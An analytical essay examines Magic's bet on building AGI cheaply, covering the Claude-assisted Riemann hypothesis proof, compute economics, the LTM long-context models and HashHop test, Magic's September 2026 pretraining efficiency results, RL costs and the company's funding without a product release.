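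In August 2026, a staff member at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the whole hypothesis with Claude. He published the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

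Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecasting site Metaculus predicted 2035 just before the announcement, and the 2040s as recently as July. Steinberger was right about the pace of progress in mathematics. He had argued in 2024 that models kept beating mathematics benchmarks sooner than prediction markets expected, and he saw no reason for this to stop.

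The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute his remark, because he was talking about AGI built with the methods of 2024, and researchers had two more years to improve them. But he seemed to think the proof would be harder than AGI, and it came while people still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Steinberger comes closest to giving a test when he describes something "everyone would agree" is AGI, and Mollick's description falls short of that.

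Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that AGI wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge says that he chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Human experts guide each other all the time, so needing guidance doesn't by itself rule out AGI. But Alpöge did much more than say what he wanted and answer questions, so Claude wasn't yet a colleague in Steinberger's sense.

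Marcus's other argument is stronger. Alpöge and Claude could check proofs with Lean, which almost never accepts a wrong one, and this makes repeated attempts so productive. Medicine and business have no comparable checker. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI itself. If he is right, the proof supports Steinberger's hopes for automated AI research more than his claim about reliability in every domain.

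## Whether a small company can do it: Magic's bet and its results

Anthropic and OpenAI, which produced many of the best results of 2026, have far more money than Magic. In 2024, Huang asked Steinberger how he could compete with much richer companies. Steinberger agreed that some of them had over $100 billion a year in revenue to spend. Magic had raised about half a billion dollars in total.

### How much compute is enough

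Steinberger argued in his interview with Sequoia Capital that only the cost of building AGI matters. If AGI costs $5 billion, a company with $500 billion could build it a hundred times over but needs to build it only once, so a rival with $5 billion might finish at nearly the same time. Both would then have something to sell, and the poorer company could use that to raise more money. Steinberger suggested that investors might earn a better return from "sufficient" funding than from unlimited funding.

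He called this a bet, which he would lose if the cost turned out to be $100 billion. Some competitors could pay that from a single year's revenue, so a cost that high would stop Magic but not them. A startup can sometimes raise a few billion dollars, however. Thinking Machines, a young lab started by former OpenAI staff, raised $2 billion in its seed round in July 2025 and was later in talks for about $6 billion more, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*.

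The bet also depends on having "all the right ideas", a condition Steinberger mentioned only in passing. Finding ideas takes compute too. In Cotra's square-root model, a lab with 100 times the experiment compute and the same number of researchers makes discoveries ten times as fast. Once AI does the research, compute supplies the labor as well. A lab with 100 times the compute could then run 100 times as many AI researchers, each with the same resources for experiments, and in this model it would make discoveries 100 times as fast.

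Premise 2 therefore counts against premise 4, because the better the loop runs on compute alone, the more a rival gains from having extra compute. Steinberger's bet is safest if few ideas are missing and his own team finds them early.

### Why Magic trains its own models

Magic could have avoided most of this expense by building its product on another company's model. Steinberger rejected that option, partly because of his goal. He said that if the supplier solved the hard problems, Magic "might as well start the company three years later".

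His commercial reason is that a model supplier can take over its customer's business. Suppose a company charges $100 a month for a coding product and pays $60 of that for the model. The supplier could raise its price to $120 and launch its own product at $90. The customer would lose money on every sale, while the supplier would still make a profit if running the model cost it $20.

Huang objected that many large companies were built on rented cloud computing. Steinberger replied that Netflix or Uber is much harder to build than a chat interface, and that only a couple of people were working on Magic's application. He made an exception for markets where revenue is spread over many companies, but didn't expect coding to be one of them.

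So far, companies that started with other firms' models have done much better than this argument suggests. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* reports that annualized revenue at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, grew from $37 million to $492 million in twelve months. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds software from a description, reached a valuation of $6.6 billion in December 2025, more than triple its value five months earlier (Nolan, 2025, in *Lovable hits $6.6 billion valuation*). Revenue isn't profit, and much of it may go to model suppliers. Those suppliers also sell their own coding agents and could still hurt their customers' businesses, but they haven't yet prevented some of those businesses from growing very large.

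Competition between suppliers is probably one reason. In September 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek's own price is $0.60 per million output tokens at off-peak hours and twice that at peak hours (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). A supplier that doubles its price risks losing customers to a model like this.

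Steinberger's argument is stronger for a model with no close substitute. If only one model could write code that nobody needs to review, its owner could charge almost anything for it or keep it for itself. His other reason holds even if there are close substitutes, because a company that rents its model from another company is not building AGI itself.

### Reading a whole codebase at once

Magic first looked for a technical advantage in long context. A change to one file of a program can break code in dozens of others, and a company's internal libraries aren't on the public internet, so a model can't have learned them in pretraining. A model that reads the entire codebase with each request has both the affected files and the internal libraries in its context.

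In June 2023 Magic announced LTM-1 (Long-Term Memory 1), with a context window of 5 million tokens. Freethink's *AI startup Magic is building a “superhuman software engineer”* reports that GitHub Copilot, the leading coding assistant, had a limit of 8,000 tokens that August. According to LLM Reference, a catalogue of language models, Magic used LTM-1 in an early-access coding product but never gave the public access to it through an API.

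The difference impressed Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, who said such a system could "reason over your entire codebase". He and his investment partner Daniel Gross put $100 million into Magic in 2024. Gross asked how much a colleague would be worth if a copilot could bring in $10 billion. That potential value is a good reason to want an AI colleague, but it doesn't show whether Magic could build one.

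LTM-2-mini followed in August 2024 with a window of 100 million tokens, or about 10 million lines of code. To show why this was difficult, Magic compared it with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. A standard transformer like Llama stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has read, and consults them each time it writes a new one. For each token, Llama has to store:

126 layers × 8 groups × 128 numbers × 2 (keys and values) × 2 bytes ≈ 0.5 megabytes

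For 100 million tokens, this comes to about 51 terabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each user would need 638 chips for this storage alone. Magic said its method needed a small fraction of one. The comparison is a little unfair because Meta didn't design Llama for such long inputs, but it shows that Magic couldn't simply have enlarged a standard model.

Holding the text is useless if the model can't find things in it. The usual test at the time, Needle in a Haystack, hides an odd sentence in a long document, such as a remark about two people having coffee in the middle of a novel about whales. A model can pass by noticing what looks out of place and forgetting the rest. Magic designed a test called HashHop to remove that clue:

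1. Fill the context with pairs of random strings in random order, such as qT7 → mB2, xR9 → kL4 and mB2 → xR9.
2. Give the model one string and ask for its partner. For qT7, the answer is mB2.
3. Ask it to follow a chain, writing down each link: qT7, mB2, xR9, kL4.
4. For a harder version, ask it to go straight from qT7 to kL4 without writing the links between them.

Every string looks equally random, so the model can't tell in advance which ones will matter, and it can't save space by summarizing. Magic trained a model on such strings. When the model wrote out the links, it was right every time up to 32 million tokens and 85% to 95% of the time at 100 million. When it had to skip one link, it scored 80% at 100 million, and it did worse with more skipped.

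Huang said these results led Sequoia to invest. They are good evidence that Magic could store and look up exact strings over a huge context, but much weaker evidence about programming. Magic's separate code prototype was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models. It built a calculator with an unfamiliar toolkit and added a password strength meter to an open-source program, but Magic admitted that the prototype's coding abilities weren't good enough yet.

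In *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery*, the programmer Asankhaya Sharma (2026) later showed how little understanding HashHop requires. An ordinary model splits a random string into several tokens and has to match one sequence of fragments to another. Sharma instead made each string a single token and gave it a random list of 128 numbers. Two such lists almost never resemble each other, so the standard attention calculation picks out the right match. His program of about 300 lines scored 100% at up to 10 million tokens. A reader pointed out that a plain text search would probably work as well, and Sharma agreed.

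Sharma says he can't know whether Magic used the same trick, and his program doesn't explain how Magic saved so much memory. His more serious objection is that models have learned to use tools. A coding agent can search a codebase and open only the files it needs, as a programmer does, so it has less need to read everything at once. DeepSeek's V4 models have context windows of 1 million tokens, a hundredth the size of LTM-2-mini's, yet Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes them as among the best candidates for long agentic tasks. Magic's larger window may still be useful for remembering months of earlier work.

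### The pretraining results of September 2026

Magic's newer results bear more directly on cost. They use a measure called bits per byte, which leon2k2k2k, in *Parameter Golf*, explains clearly. The model reads a text it has never seen and, before each token, assigns a probability p to every token that might come next. The penalty for the token that actually comes next is −log₂ p:

- If p is 1, the penalty is 0 bits.
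- If p is 0.5, it is 1 bit.
- If p is 0.01, it is about 6.6 bits.

The score is the total of the penalties divided by the length of the text in bytes, and lower is better. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

Magic tested its models on private code (its own and some bought from other startups), recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. It removed anything that closely matched its training data. It compared its models with the best open ones it could get from DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Nvidia (which makes Nemotron). All were base models, which have been through pretraining but no later training.

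| Base model | Training compute (operations) | Private code | Research papers | Math solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, smaller run | 0.16 × 10²⁴ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, larger run | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.206 | 0.415 | 0.710 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
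| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |

The smaller run cost about $0.5 million and roughly matched DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic estimates, from a curve fitted to its own runs, that it needs 48 times less compute to equal V4 Pro on private code, 45 times less on papers and 127 times less on mathematics. The larger run cost about $4 million and beat all four open models on all three kinds of text. Magic estimates that producing an equally good model with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million. The direct comparison is impressive even without that extrapolation, because the larger run used only a sixth of V4 Pro's compute.

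Magic says the savings come from tens of changes to the model's design, training and data. By its own measure, its recipe became 1.9 times more efficient between late 2024 and early 2026, then another 11 times by July and another 24 times by September. Some of the savings probably come from specializing. Magic wants a model for code and AI research and gives low priority to local news, sports and facts about notable people, which general-purpose models also have to learn. This focus suits its plan to automate software engineering first.

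The results support Steinberger's claim about cost because loss falls fairly predictably as compute grows. If pretraining a model good enough for AGI would cost $100 billion with a recipe like DeepSeek's, a recipe 50 times more efficient would cut that to $2 billion. That is about four times what Magic had raised by 2024, but investors have given a young lab that much. This assumes that the advantage would hold at a much larger scale and that pretraining is the main expense.

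Magic's lead over the leading labs is harder to measure, because the base models behind Claude, GPT and Gemini aren't public. Magic cites evidence that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient. If so, Magic's lead on private code would shrink from 31 times to about 12 times over Kimi K3 and 9 times over Muse Spark. The loss of OpenAI's models also fell unusually fast in 2026, so the company's training recipe may have improved a lot too. A rival that matched Magic's efficiency and had a hundred times as many chips would still have the full advantage of its extra compute.

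The count of operations also leaves out part of the cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* separates better algorithms from the engineering that keeps chips busy, which isn't in the count but is just as important to the cost. The $4 million covers one successful run, not the failed runs, experiments and salaries that led to it.

### From predicting text to doing the work

A model that predicts code well must have learned a lot about how programs work. But the test measures only how well the model predicts what comes next when it is given all the earlier code. An engineer has to decide what to write, run it, find out why it fails and keep going for days, and a good score in bits per byte doesn't show that a model can do this.

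In Magic's own tests, models that were equally good at predicting text could differ widely in how well they solved problems. Magic briefly trained its larger model with RL on mathematics and tested it on 400 private competition problems. The model solved 72%, compared with 75% for Kimi K3, 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The smaller Magic model had matched V4 Pro at predicting text but solved only 31%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra predicted mathematical reasoning better than V4 Pro but solved just 27%. Magic suspects that Nvidia's later training was weaker, which would mean that most of the work of making a model good at solving problems can remain even after good pretraining.

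A score of 72% after so little RL is still a good sign for Magic. The model went straight from pretraining to RL, without first being trained to copy worked examples or another model's answers. It scored above 90% on AIME, a math competition for high school students, after RL that used only about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining.

Long engineering tasks will probably cost much more. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains why by comparing how much information a model gets from pretraining and from RL. In pretraining, a model learns up to about 16 bits from each token. In RL, it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, which is one bit. The 16-bit limit is generous, since at Magic's score for private code a typical four-byte token carries less than one bit. Even at that rate, 16,000 tokens of code would give the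 model over 10,000 bits, while an equally long RL attempt at a math problem gives it at most one.

A week-long programming task makes this worse, because the attempt is far longer and the result is harder to score. Magic's cheap pretraining therefore doesn't show how much the stage it is starting now will cost, which is the stage Steinberger considered most important for AGI.

### Funding, and two years without a release

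Magic put its total funding at $515 million in August 2024. The Decoder's *LTM-2-mini sets new record for AI context processing* reported $465 million, the sum of the rounds Magic had announced. AIM Research's *How Magic AI Raised Millions to Revolutionize Coding* found it remarkable that a company could raise so much before launching a commercial product. Magic then published almost nothing about its research for two years. In January 2025 Flat Capital's *Flat invests 9 MSEK in the AI and code generating company Magic* announced that Flat had bought less than $1 million in Magic shares from existing holders, so the money didn't go to Magic.

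Steinberger had partly explained the lack of a product in advance when he told Sequoia Capital that he didn't want to launch anything short of an AI colleague, though he would probably have to. Waiting meant giving up revenue and customer feedback, which he had valued in 2023 as a benefit of Magic's early code-completion product. Cognition's annualized revenue is now close to everything Magic had raised by August 2024. Magic needs billions of dollars for compute, and it might have reached that sum sooner by selling an assistant built on another company's model.

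As of 1 December 2026, LLM Reference still listed LTM-2-mini as Magic's latest model. The job site Simplify puts Magic's funding at $768 million by October 2026, but cites no source and lists $465 million elsewhere on the same page. Magic wrote in September that it looked forward to "releasing the thing", but gave no date. Until the release, programmers can't find out whether a model that predicts their code with so little compute can also write it.
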